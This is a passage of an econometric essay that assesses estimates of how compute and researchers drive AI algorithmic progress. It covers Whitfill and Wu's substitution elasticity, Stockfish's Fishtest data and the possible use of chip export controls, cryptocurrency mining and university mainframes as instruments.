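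Even that interval is probably too narrow, because its formula assumes a strong instrument. A first stage as weak as 9.88 also tends to pull the estimate towards the ordinary regression's estimate. Some intervals remain valid with weak instruments, but the paper does not report one.

Even a perfect version of this instrument would answer only part of the research question. Because it shifts the price of labour, it can help estimate how companies substitute between researchers and research compute, but not how much a model improves with more training compute. The data also contain no measure of model performance or algorithmic quality. Separating the effects of algorithms and compute on performance would require an instrument that shifts compute itself, such as a shock to chip supply.

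### Research compute as a third of training compute

Whitfill and Wu call research compute their coarsest variable. Their one-third ratio of research to training compute comes from reports by *The Information* that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the $1 billion was an accounting charge for spending spread over several years, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes research from training. Epoch AI therefore combined the two categories into a total of $5 billion, which is the basis of the earlier estimate that experiments took 90 per cent.

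*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) later put the share of final runs at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, so the ratio may differ between companies. The 90 per cent estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other development work as on final runs, whereas the 2025 study assumes that this work used a third as much compute as final runs. The two ratios differ nearly thirtyfold, though the difference would be smaller if measured in operations rather than dollars, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

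A reader of the study pointed out that, by its method, OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, yet the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that a constant proportional error does not bias the estimate. If true research compute is always q times the recorded amount, ln q changes the intercept but not the slope. With a separate intercept for each company, q can differ between companies, as long as it does not change over time in step with relative prices.

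If q does change, then

true σ = fitted slope + change in ln q per log unit of w / r

The true ratio of research to training compute would have to fall by two-thirds every time relative wages doubled to bring the raw-compute estimate down from 2.58 to 1. Such a steep fall seems unlikely, so this error alone probably does not explain why the estimate is above 1. Still, the ratio is unlikely to have stayed constant for a decade. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before.

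The one-third assumption does much more damage to the estimate for frontier-sized experiments. Because recorded K is always T / 3, ln (K / H) equals ln T − ln 3 − ln H. The regression therefore has ln T on both sides. Moving it all to one side gives

ln H = constant − σ · ln (w / r) + σ · ln T

The equation no longer includes research compute. The estimate of −0.10 means only that, at a given level of training compute, headcount was 0.10 per cent higher when relative wages were 1 per cent higher. The instrumented estimate of 0.13 has the same problem, because instrumenting for prices does not make up for the missing data on research compute.

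If a company's headcount doubled every time its training compute rose tenfold, training compute would predict headcount perfectly, and the coefficient on relative wages would be exactly zero regardless of how much the company spent on experiments. Real headcounts follow training compute less closely, but both grew as the companies expanded, which pushes the estimate towards zero. This shared growth also helps explain why the regression accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in its outcome.

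In the same example, the coefficient on ln T in the headcount equation is 0.30, because ln 2 / ln 10 is 0.30. Under the model, this coefficient should also equal σ, so the two coefficients give contradictory estimates of σ. Whitfill and Wu report only the coefficient on relative wages, but their data suggest a similar contradiction. If σ were zero, companies would hire in proportion to the number of frontier-sized experiments they could run. The one-third assumption keeps that number constant, so headcounts should not have grown. But the study's headcounts for OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, according to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues.

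Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. They also suggest a test that counts against the raw-compute version. If that version were correct, adding training compute as a control should not change the coefficient on prices. This test does not work with their data, because the control would change the coefficient even if the raw-compute version were true. Anything that raises recorded compute per employee, apart from a smaller headcount, also raises training compute, since one is a fixed fraction of the other.

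Forethought notes that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, so Davidson's point that algorithmic progress has not slowed also counts against the frontier version. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive and say it is unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experimental compute.

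### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Another objection to the raw-compute version is that rental prices understate how much cheaper compute has become. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. Whitfill accepted the point and reran the regression assuming that algorithmic quality doubled every eight months. The estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). The paper's appendix reports the same figure for an adjusted price of compute and describes the result as qualitatively similar, although the adjustment moves the estimate from above 1 to below 1.

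The adjustment seems to be incomplete. Whitfill's equation multiplies the price ratio by algorithmic quality, A, but leaves the quantity of compute unchanged. If each operation does more useful work, the company also has more effective research compute, so the equation should be

ln (A · K / H) = constant + σ · ln (A · w / r)

The published figures allow a rough correction. If every series followed a steady trend, slopes of 2.58 and 0.89 would imply that relative wages rose by about 0.55 log units a year and compute per employee by about 1.42. Doubling every eight months adds 1.04 log units a year to both. The corrected elasticity is (1.42 + 1.04) / (0.55 + 1.04), or about 1.5. This is much closer to 1 but still above it, so compute and labour remain substitutes.

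In the frontier version, A cancels out because better algorithms increase the effective compute of both the experiments and the training runs they have to match. Whitfill noted that a company could avoid this if it stopped making its largest models bigger. Each new algorithm would then let it run more experiments of the same size.

The objection also changes what σ implies for an intelligence explosion. The original model held research compute fixed while AI labour grew. If better algorithms let the same hardware run more AI researchers and more experiments, both inputs grow. Whitfill concluded that in this case an explosion could happen even if the two inputs are complements, provided that the returns to research are high enough for both kinds of efficiency.

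### Whether companies minimise costs

All the estimates assume that companies buy the cheapest combination of researchers and compute at market prices. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its progress 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times as fast. If so, a company minimising its costs would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The critic put the actual ratio at 0.28, about one-ninth of that.

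Whitfill replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That ratio of salaries to compute, 0.7, would reduce the discrepancy to 3.5-fold. But Epoch AI's later estimate implies that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research and development compute, excluding final training runs, which would lower the ratio to 0.16 and increase the discrepancy to about sixteenfold. The critic's guesses about productivity may be wrong, and they concern a different company.

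Market prices may also differ from what the companies paid. The critic pointed out that partnerships such as Amazon's with Anthropic may supply compute on special terms, that employees receive much of their pay in shares, and that a fast-growing company may find it harder to train and manage new staff than to pay them. Whitfill agreed that hiring costs and bulk discounts could bias the estimate, especially if they changed over time, and suggested controlling for the previous year's headcount. Whitfill also accepted that σ may have changed as the industry grew.

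Whitfill and Wu planned a randomised trial as their next step. It would measure research progress directly, so it would not need the assumption about costs.

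## A chess engine with good data and no instrument

Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much research compute their four companies used. For the chess program Stockfish, however, the developers publish the results of the experiments they use to decide which changes to accept. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used these records to estimate how much faster the program improves when its developers run more experiments. Doubling the number of experiments was associated with about 31 per cent faster progress. But the researchers could not establish that the experiments caused the progress, because they found no usable instrument.

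### How a change gets into Stockfish

Stockfish is one of the strongest chess programs, and anyone can propose a patch (a change to its code). Most patches make so little difference that developers need tens of thousands of games to tell whether they help. Developers run these games on Fishtest, a system written by Gary Linscott that, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki, takes the idea of volunteer computing from SETI@home. As Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains, each volunteer's computer downloads the current program and the patched one, plays them against each other and sends the results to a central server. The server also prioritises the tests.

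Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes two rounds of testing for a patch. In the first, each side has 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. If the patch passes, it goes to a second round with six times as much thinking time. If it passes again, the developer can ask the project's maintainers to accept it.

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about the patch as game results come in, so the number of games is not fixed in advance. In the first round, the hypotheses are that the patch adds nothing and that it adds 2 points on a version of the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. The patch passes once the results are about 19 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and fails once the reverse is true.

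A test can therefore be short or very long. A patch from January 2026 needed 115,520 fast games and 63,672 slow ones (NextChessMove, *Dev Builds » 20260101-1453*, 2026). Another needed only 18,400 fast games but 454,338 slow ones (NextChessMove, *Dev Builds » 20250427-1814*, 2025). Allowing for the longer thinking time in the slow games, testing the second patch took about 5.5 times as much computing as testing the first.

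### Measuring efficiency and research input

Erdil and colleagues measured software efficiency, the factor by which better code has reduced the computing time needed for a given playing strength. This is the chess counterpart of algorithmic quality, with thinking time in place of training compute. They took the Elo ratings of successive versions and converted each gain with the formula

efficiency gain = exp(Elo gain / 143)

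so a gain of 99 points counts as a doubling of efficiency. The constant matches an estimate in Stockfish's *Useful data* that a 1 per cent speedup is worth 1.43 Elo points in slow games. Developers can check such figures by giving one version of the program more time and seeing how much better it plays. In chess, then, an experiment can measure the counterpart of the compute slope without any selection bias.

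However, the estimate of 1.43 points is meant only for speedups below about 5 per cent, and the formula extends it to much larger ones. In one older match, eight times the thinking time added 218 points, while the formula predicts 297. A constant of about 105 would fit that match better.

To play as well as Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much thinking time in fast games and about 16 times as much in slow ones, so no single constant can be right at every time limit. Some of the improvement between the two versions is therefore scale-dependent, like the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs.

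Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the tests that Fishtest completed each day. The count is a sensible measure because developers test almost every change to how the program plays, and the project's records go back years. Each test requires an idea from a developer and computing power from volunteers, so the count reflects both labour and research compute but cannot separate them. It also excludes work done elsewhere, such as training the neural networks that developers upload to Fishtest for testing.

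### The production of ideas

The estimates come from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is software efficiency, I is the number of tests per day and θ sets the overall pace. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the program improves. λ measures how strongly progress responds to more tests at a given level of efficiency. The return to research effort, r, is λ / β. Whitfill and Wu's equation has the same form, with φ equal to 1 − β.

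| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Each doubling of efficiency makes further progress 28 per cent slower |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Doubling the tests makes progress 31 per cent faster |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | In the long run, 1 per cent more tests raises efficiency by 0.825 per cent |

Forecasters care most about whether r is above 1. This is equivalent to φ + λ > 1, which is Whitfill and Wu's condition for a software intelligence explosion when labour can replace compute.

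The Stockfish estimate of r is slightly below 1, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.53 to 1.12. The estimate also depends on the conversion from Elo. Replacing 143 with 105 in that conversion would make every logarithm of efficiency 1.36 times as large. This would lower β to 0.35 and raise r to about 1.13, while λ would stay the same.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that even a reliable estimate of r would not settle the matter if experiments are a bottleneck. Fishtest games have fixed time limits, so a more efficient chess program plays better but does not finish its tests any sooner.

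The Stockfish data are unusually good for a study of this kind. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of tests. They also applied the equation to American productivity from 1948 to 2014, but researcher numbers and productivity rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that the 67 years of data gave only about as much information for separating β from λ as three independent observations would. The number of Stockfish tests followed efficiency much less closely, so they could estimate both parameters. For four other areas of software, including computer vision and linear programming, they had only an average rate of progress, and their median estimates of r ranged from 1.1 to 3.5, with very wide intervals.

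The detailed records also greatly changed the estimate of r. Analysts with less data often estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the input. For Stockfish, that gives 55 / 23, or 2.4, almost three times the estimate of 0.825 from the detailed records. The shortcut assumes that the two growth rates have settled into a steady relationship. If r is 0.825, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent, so Stockfish's progress should eventually slow.

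The evidence that tests matter at all is weaker than the table suggests. λ is five standard errors from zero, which would normally all but rule out chance. But a separate statistical comparison with a model in which tests have no effect gave a p-value of 0.004, which would correspond to a standard error of about 0.14 instead of 0.079. When the researchers fitted both models to the first 80 per cent of the data and used them to predict the rest, the model in which tests matter did only slightly better.

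### Why tests and progress move together

Suppose Fishtest runs 100 tests a day in an ordinary month and efficiency rises by 3 per cent. The next month, someone discovers a promising technique. Excited contributors run 200 tests a day, and efficiency rises by 4 per cent. If the technique would have produced the same gain with 100 tests a day, the extra tests achieved nothing. But an analyst who sees only the totals would estimate λ as ln (4/3) / ln 2, or 0.42, slightly above the published figure.

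Something like this may have happened in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. Efficiency jumped, and according to the Chessprogramming Wiki, code changes and ideas then increased significantly. Erdil and colleagues' statistical model allows for sudden jumps in efficiency but does not correct for contributors' response to them.

The bias could also make tests look less useful than they are. If contributors test more ideas that are unlikely to work when good ideas run out, the number of tests will be highest when progress is slowest. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the bias could go either way, and that it could overturn their finding that tests matter.

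Fishtest's rules create another link between good ideas and the number of tests. A patch that fails the first round usually counts as one test, while a patch that passes goes on to a second. A run of good ideas therefore raises the count even if developers submit no more patches than usual. The count also depends on how long each test takes. *SPRT questions*, a discussion on a chess programming forum, explains that a test takes the most games on average when the patch's true gain is midway between the two hypotheses. Clearly bad patches fail quickly, so the same computers can complete more tests when the ideas are poor.

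Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument that would affect progress only through the number of tests. They found none that had enough data and required a much more plausible assumption than treating the number of tests as unrelated to how promising the ideas were, so they assumed the two were unrelated. Recording tests every minute instead of every day would not make this assumption more plausible, because the records do not show why contributors ran more tests in some months than in others.

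### Possible instruments

Erdil and colleagues do not list the instruments they rejected. The three candidates here do not come from their paper, and the events are hypothetical.

Any instrument would have to be fairly strong. In a linear regression, using an instrument divides the ordinary standard error by the correlation between the instrument and the input. An instrument that explained 10 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of tests would raise the standard error of λ from 0.079 to about 0.25. The 95 per cent margin would be ±0.49, which is larger than the estimate.

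**Volunteers' computers.** A university might lend Fishtest a large cluster during the summer holidays, or a company that had donated machines might close its data centre. Either event could change the number of tests considerably. Stockfish's guide discourages developers from running too many tests at once because this slows each one down, which suggests that computing power is often scarce. But if no patches were waiting, new machines would only make the current tests finish sooner.

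The reason a donor starts or stops donating matters most. A holiday or a bankruptcy has little to do with chess ideas, but a donor who joins after reading about an exciting new version is responding to progress. The analyst would have to exclude that donor, along with any who leave because progress has stalled.

Large donations may also change the kind of testing. According to Stockfish's *Running the worker*, machines with more than 32 cores work only on slow games. A big cluster could therefore speed up only the second round, so the result would not apply to an ordinary increase in testing. If the donor also lent machines for training neural networks, the exclusion restriction would fail.

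An analyst would need daily records of each volunteer's computing time, the reasons large donors joined or left, and the number of patches waiting. Computing time would also be a better measure of the research input than the number of tests, since one test can use many times as much computing time as another.

**Server outages.** If the central server breaks down, testing stops everywhere. A disk failure is about as close to random as events in an observational study get. But a server can also crash because too many people are submitting patches, which happens when ideas look promising, and maintainers may schedule repairs for quiet periods. The analyst would need a log of the cause and length of every outage.

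The larger problem is that most outages would be too short to have a measurable effect. Losing one day in a month removes about 3 per cent of the tests, which at the estimated λ would slow progress by 1.3 per cent. Stockfish gained very roughly 6 Elo points a month over the period studied, so the loss would be about 0.08 points. Judging by the errors in Stockfish's published matches, even a 40,000-game match has a margin of error of nearly 2 points. Detecting the effect would take around 2,000 such outages. Fishtest may also catch up on the missed tests within days, because developers can keep writing patches while the server is down.

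**Changes in the test rules.** The maintainers can change how much evidence a patch needs to pass. Halving the gap between the two hypotheses roughly quadruples the number of games per test, so the same computers complete far fewer tests. Such a change would be easy to date exactly, and its effect on the number of tests could be large.

This candidate nevertheless fails the exclusion restriction, because the rules also determine which patches are accepted. A stricter rule might keep out harmful patches or detect smaller improvements, and either would affect progress even if the number of tests stayed the same. Independence is also doubtful. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* notes that stronger programs generally use narrower gaps, so maintainers probably tighten the rules as large improvements become rare.

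A dated history of the rules would still help correct the data. When a stricter rule makes tests longer, volunteers complete fewer tests with the same computing power. An analyst who knew the number of games and the time limit for every test could calculate the computing power used and avoid mistaking a rule change for a fall in research.

Donations and withdrawals for reasons unrelated to chess are therefore the most promising of the three, but there may not be enough large ones. Since the server already controls the queue, the maintainers could instead randomise the whole project's research budget themselves. Each month, a coin toss would decide whether half the volunteers' computers stayed idle. If λ is 0.392, progress would be about 24 per cent slower in the months with half the computers, a difference of roughly 1.4 Elo points. The experiment would have to run for at least two years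 because of measurement error alone, and longer because the quality of ideas varies. The maintainers would also have to persuade volunteers to leave their computers idle half the time.

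## Shocks to chip supply as possible instruments

Nobody outside a frontier AI company can switch off its chips at random, as Stockfish's maintainers could with volunteers' computers. An outside analyst therefore needs an instrument that shifts compute itself, which Whitfill and Wu's local wages do not. American export controls and cryptocurrency mining booms are candidates. None of the events so far gives a valid estimate of the compute slope for frontier models, but some are nearly good enough to answer narrower questions.

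### Export controls on chips for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has repeatedly changed the rules. AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) and Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* give most of the dates in the table. The 2026 entries also draw on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

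| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It adds chips designed to fall just below the first limits, and covers overseas companies with headquarters in China |
| January 2025 | It announces a worldwide licence requirement, which the next administration declines to enforce |
| April 2025 | It requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China |
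| July to September 2025 | It agrees to license the H20, but Beijing reportedly bars Chinese firms from buying it |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | It allows sales of the more powerful H200 and starts to review applications case by case |
| May 2026 | It confirms that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need licences |
| November 2026 | It restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and requires licences for five more countries |

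The controls hit developers based in China, and the first stage initially looks strong. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes critical shortages at Chinese developers.

But Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than Anthropic even without the export controls. The first stage is only the part of the gap that the controls caused, and nobody seems to have measured it. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall gap between American and Chinese companies has changed little over time. That could mean the controls were ineffective, or that they stopped China from catching up.

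Chinese developers also had ways around the rules. DeepSeek acquired a cluster of 10,000 A100 chips before the restrictions began, according to The Wire China. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes Tencent's use of A100s for research and how published code can reveal which chips a developer has. Other companies rented chips in places such as Singapore. Smuggling may also have been substantial. Reuters reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including AI servers.

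Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provides evidence of which chips individual companies used. A model starts training from random numbers, which leave traces in the finished model. The investigators could identify the type of chip by working out which hardware would have produced those numbers. DeepSeek's models match Nvidia's older Hopper chips up to December 2024 and its newer Blackwell chips from April 2026. Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group made the same change between January and October 2026, although nobody has reported a licence to export Blackwell chips to China. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu AI still match Hopper.

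An instrument based only on whether a developer is Chinese would therefore treat companies with very different access to chips as if the controls had affected them equally. Using each company's actual access instead would bring back selection bias, since the companies that obtained Blackwell chips may also have had the most money or the best engineers. The fingerprints also do not show how many chips a company had.

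It can be hard to establish which chips even a single model was trained on. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports that Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4's training. PC Gamer's *DeepSeek has reportedly denied Nvidia and AMD early access* quotes an unnamed American official who claimed that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia. Both claims could be true, since Huawei's covers only part of the training.

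The controls may also have made records of compute less reliable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls gave Chinese owners a reason to hide their computing clusters, especially any with smuggled chips, although it finds only a limited effect on its own database. Suppose Chinese developers appear to have a tenth of their rivals' compute but really have a fifth. The denominator of the Wald ratio is then ln 10 instead of ln 5, which makes the estimated slope 30 per cent too low.

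A chip shortage does not necessarily reduce training compute. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* notes that Chinese developers still produce highly competitive models but may find it harder to offer them to many users. If a company keeps its training runs going by serving fewer customers, the controls reduce its total compute but barely change its training compute, so the first stage is close to zero.

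### DeepSeek-V3 and the effect of scarcity

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known model trained under the controls. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on H100s, about 11 times as many. According to Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress, Nvidia developed the H800, a degraded H100, to comply with the 2022 rule. Allen also points out that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the hundreds of experiments before the final run.

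Suppose the two models scored equally well, the difference in hours reflected the difference in training compute, and an analyst attributed that entire difference in compute to the controls. The Wald ratio would be zero divided by ln 11, which implies that compute has no effect. Controlled training runs rule that out, so DeepSeek must have had better algorithms or data. Josephson points to its more compact attention mechanism, mixture-of-experts design and lower-precision arithmetic. A comparison of two models cannot show whether DeepSeek would have adopted these methods without the controls.

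Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that, if DeepSeek's cost figures are accurate, scarcity has led Chinese engineers to innovate in ways that American engineers with plenty of compute have not. This would violate the exclusion restriction, because the controls would affect performance through algorithmic quality as well as compute. If m is the gain in ln algorithmic quality for each log unit of compute that a developer loses, then

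estimated slope = true slope × (1 − m)

If losing nine tenths of their compute led developers to double their efficiency, m would be ln 2 / ln 10, or 0.30. The analyst would then estimate a slope of 3.5 points per log unit instead of the lottery's 5.05, and would overstate algorithmic progress.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects the claim about scarcity because leading American companies also work constantly on efficiency. The fuller text in The Wire China adds that a shortage of compute limits experiments, and that if scarcity produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. The argument about start-ups is weak because scarcity could push developers towards efficiency without giving them the money and staff they need to lead.

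Epoch AI accepts that developers with less compute have more reason to try risky methods that might save a lot of it, because a failure wastes more in a larger training run. But it notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from companies with plenty of compute. Mertens and colleagues' estimates also fit poorly with the idea that scarce compute makes developers more efficient, since they put Microsoft's efficiency far above DeepSeek's.

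The instrument gives a biased estimate on either account. If Brookings is right, the controls improved Chinese algorithms and the estimated slope is too shallow. If RAND is right that the controls limited experiments, Chinese algorithms improved more slowly and the slope is too steep. The estimate would be correct only if both effects were negligible or cancelled out.

Distillation is a separate problem because it can make compute look less valuable than it is. If Anthropic's extra chips produce a better Claude and MiniMax trains on its outputs, American compute raises Chinese scores too, and the difference in performance shrinks. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, according to The Straits Times. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows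 a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

Copying published methods should cause less bias, because each group can copy the other. If American companies quickly adopt DeepSeek's methods, the two groups' algorithms become more alike again.

### Finding a comparison group

An analyst could compare how Chinese and American models improved before and after October 2022. However, anything else that affected the two countries differently would also influence the result. ChatGPT, for example, appeared only a month later. Whitfill and Wu's data on DeepSeek also begin in 2023, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

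Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied an older American rule using a better comparison group. In July 2006, American officials proposed restricting exports to China of 77 types of product with both civilian and military uses. After public comments and a review, they dropped 18 types and restricted the other 59 from June 2007. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with Chinese firms that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. Both groups had bought American goods that officials considered sensitive, so they were probably more alike than Chinese and American firms are.

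The regression included a constant for each firm and one for each Chinese county in each year. It also allowed firms with different earlier growth and research spending to follow different paths over time.

| Outcome | Effect relative to the earlier average |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled goods imported from the US | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Spending on research and development | +49.1% |
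| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |

The fall in imports is the first stage. The fall in imports from all countries matters more than the fall in imports from the US, because firms could in principle have replaced American goods with others. For AI chips, the corresponding measure would be a developer's total computing power, including smuggled chips, rented chips and those made by Huawei.

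The comparison is credible but imperfect. Officials chose which products to drop mainly by their military use, and also considered whether China could buy them elsewhere. If Beijing gave more research money to militarily important industries after 2007, some of the effect attributed to the controls would actually come from that funding. Liu and colleagues checked their findings by matching similar firms, but matching cannot remove differences that are not in the data.

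The increase in research makes it harder to assume that restricted developers leave their methods unchanged, which is a problem for using chip controls as an instrument. Firms that lost imports applied for more patents even in unrelated technologies, and their Chinese suppliers' applications in the restricted technologies more than quadrupled. However, patents are a crude measure of innovation, and the 2007 rule covered very different goods.

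Sanctions on particular companies have even wider effects. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines the Entity List, which names organisations that need licences for most American technology. Listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 per cent and its employment by 33 per cent. An AI developer on the list could therefore lose researchers as well as chips. Albertson and colleagues also stress that listing is not random, because officials tend to list firms in strategic industries.

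The H200 licences might have provided a closer match to Liu's comparison, since all the applicants wanted the same kind of chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that officials approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists approvals of 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Delivering that many chips would be a large shock. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

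However, most of the chips did not arrive. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the largest orders are listed as "not shipped" in the records. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that an American official described deliveries as very few in July, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Approvals would therefore be a weak instrument, because they would barely predict how many chips a company received. Delivery records would solve that problem, but officials' reasons for approving one company and not another could still be related to its research.

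### Cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners compete with AI developers for graphics processing units (GPUs) but have no stake in the quality of AI algorithms. Until September 2022, people could earn Ethereum by running calculations on GPUs. When Ethereum's price rose, mining became more profitable and miners bid for more GPUs.

Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, compared Ethereum's price with daily resale prices of four Nvidia cards from June to September 2021. A 1 per cent rise in Ethereum's price came with a 0.22 per cent rise in the price of the RTX 3080 and a 0.19 per cent rise for the RTX 3060 Ti, the two cards that gave miners the most computing for their money. The prices of the other two cards had no significant link to Ethereum's, which is what Wilson expected if people other than miners were setting those prices.

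These results cover only half of the first stage, because they show how Ethereum affected prices but not how much compute AI researchers used. Even that half is weak, with F statistics of 8.4 for the RTX 3080 and 4.1 for the RTX 3060 Ti, below the usual minimum of 10. When Wilson added data up to December 2021, the response of the RTX 3080's price fell to 0.15 per cent and the link for the RTX 3060 Ti was no longer significant. Buyers may have been preparing for the end of mining, which the Ethereum Foundation had already announced.

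The end of Ethereum mining in September 2022 freed a large number of GPUs, but it is almost useless as an instrument because the first chip export controls followed three weeks later and ChatGPT within three months. The end of mining and the export controls may even have affected the same researchers. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tests whether discarded mining cards could partly relieve the shortage that the controls caused in China.

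A mining rush in 2026 is easier to isolate. Pearl is a cryptocurrency network whose promoters say its miners perform useful AI calculations. Basu (2026) found in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* that the main mining program apparently just multiplies random matrices. Rental prices for budget GPUs on the marketplace Vast.ai rose by about 38 per cent, and the share in use rose from 57 to 94 per cent. Prices for data-centre GPUs, which miners used less, rose by about 15 per cent. Basu therefore attributes about 15 percentage points of the rise in budget GPU prices to general AI demand and the remaining 23 to Pearl.

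The timing supports this explanation. The median price of renting an RTX 3090 had been flat for six months, then rose from $0.145 to $0.276 an hour in the two weeks after the mining program's release on 15 May. The 23-point figure is less certain. It would be too low if researchers who could no longer afford budget GPUs moved to data-centre ones, because Pearl would then also have caused some of the 15 per cent rise.

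The rush raised costs for independent researchers and small groups that rent cheap GPUs. In Basu's example, the cost of 100 GPU-hours a month rises from $15 to $21. A researcher with $15 to spend could afford 71 hours, a loss of 0.34 log units of compute. If scores change with log compute at the rate found in the lottery, a model trained with that smaller budget would score 1.7 points lower.

However, the data do not show that researchers used less compute. Before the rush, 43 per cent of the budget machines were idle. Basu estimates how many machines miners took by looking at the rise in use, which implicitly assumes that everyone else kept renting as many as before. Researchers may have paid more for the same number of hours. An analyst would need the researchers' rental records to measure the first stage.

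The exclusion restriction is fairly plausible over a few weeks, since the release date of a mining program has little to do with how good small teams' AI methods are. Over a longer period, teams might respond to high prices by making their code more efficient, and some might switch from AI to mining. Basu describes one person who moved five GPUs from an AI rental service to Pearl. Good records could still give a reasonable estimate of the compute slope for small models, but it may not apply to frontier companies, which do not depend on rented gaming cards.

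The 2026 shortage of memory chips also raised hardware costs, but it would be a much worse instrument because AI companies' own demand caused it. Suppose a new algorithm makes large training runs more worthwhile, so AI companies order more hardware, which raises memory prices. High prices would then coincide with better algorithms, which would violate independence. Comparing companies in the same year would remove the shared price increase, but the companies with the best methods may also have ordered the most memory in advance.

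### University computers and the ImageNet contest

Older changes in access to computers are more informative about how much additional compute speeds up discovery. Aldighieri and Malpassi, in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, a draft from April 2026, studied the arrival of mainframes at 184 American universities between 1951 and 1969. Similar universities got their first computers years apart. New York University installed a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago received one as a donation in 1958.

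Comparing universities with and without computers could mislead, because a growing university might both install a computer and publish more for other reasons. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore also compared subjects within each university. They measured how much each subject had relied on manual or mechanical calculation in papers from 1940 to 1944, before digital computers existed.

Suppose publications grow by 30 per cent in calculation-heavy subjects and 20 per cent in other subjects at universities with a new computer. At universities still waiting for one, they grow by 12 and 10 per cent. The estimated effect is (30 − 20) − (12 − 10), or 8 percentage points. Economists call this a triple difference. It removes growth common to all subjects at a university, so it also leaves out any benefit of the computer that all subjects share.

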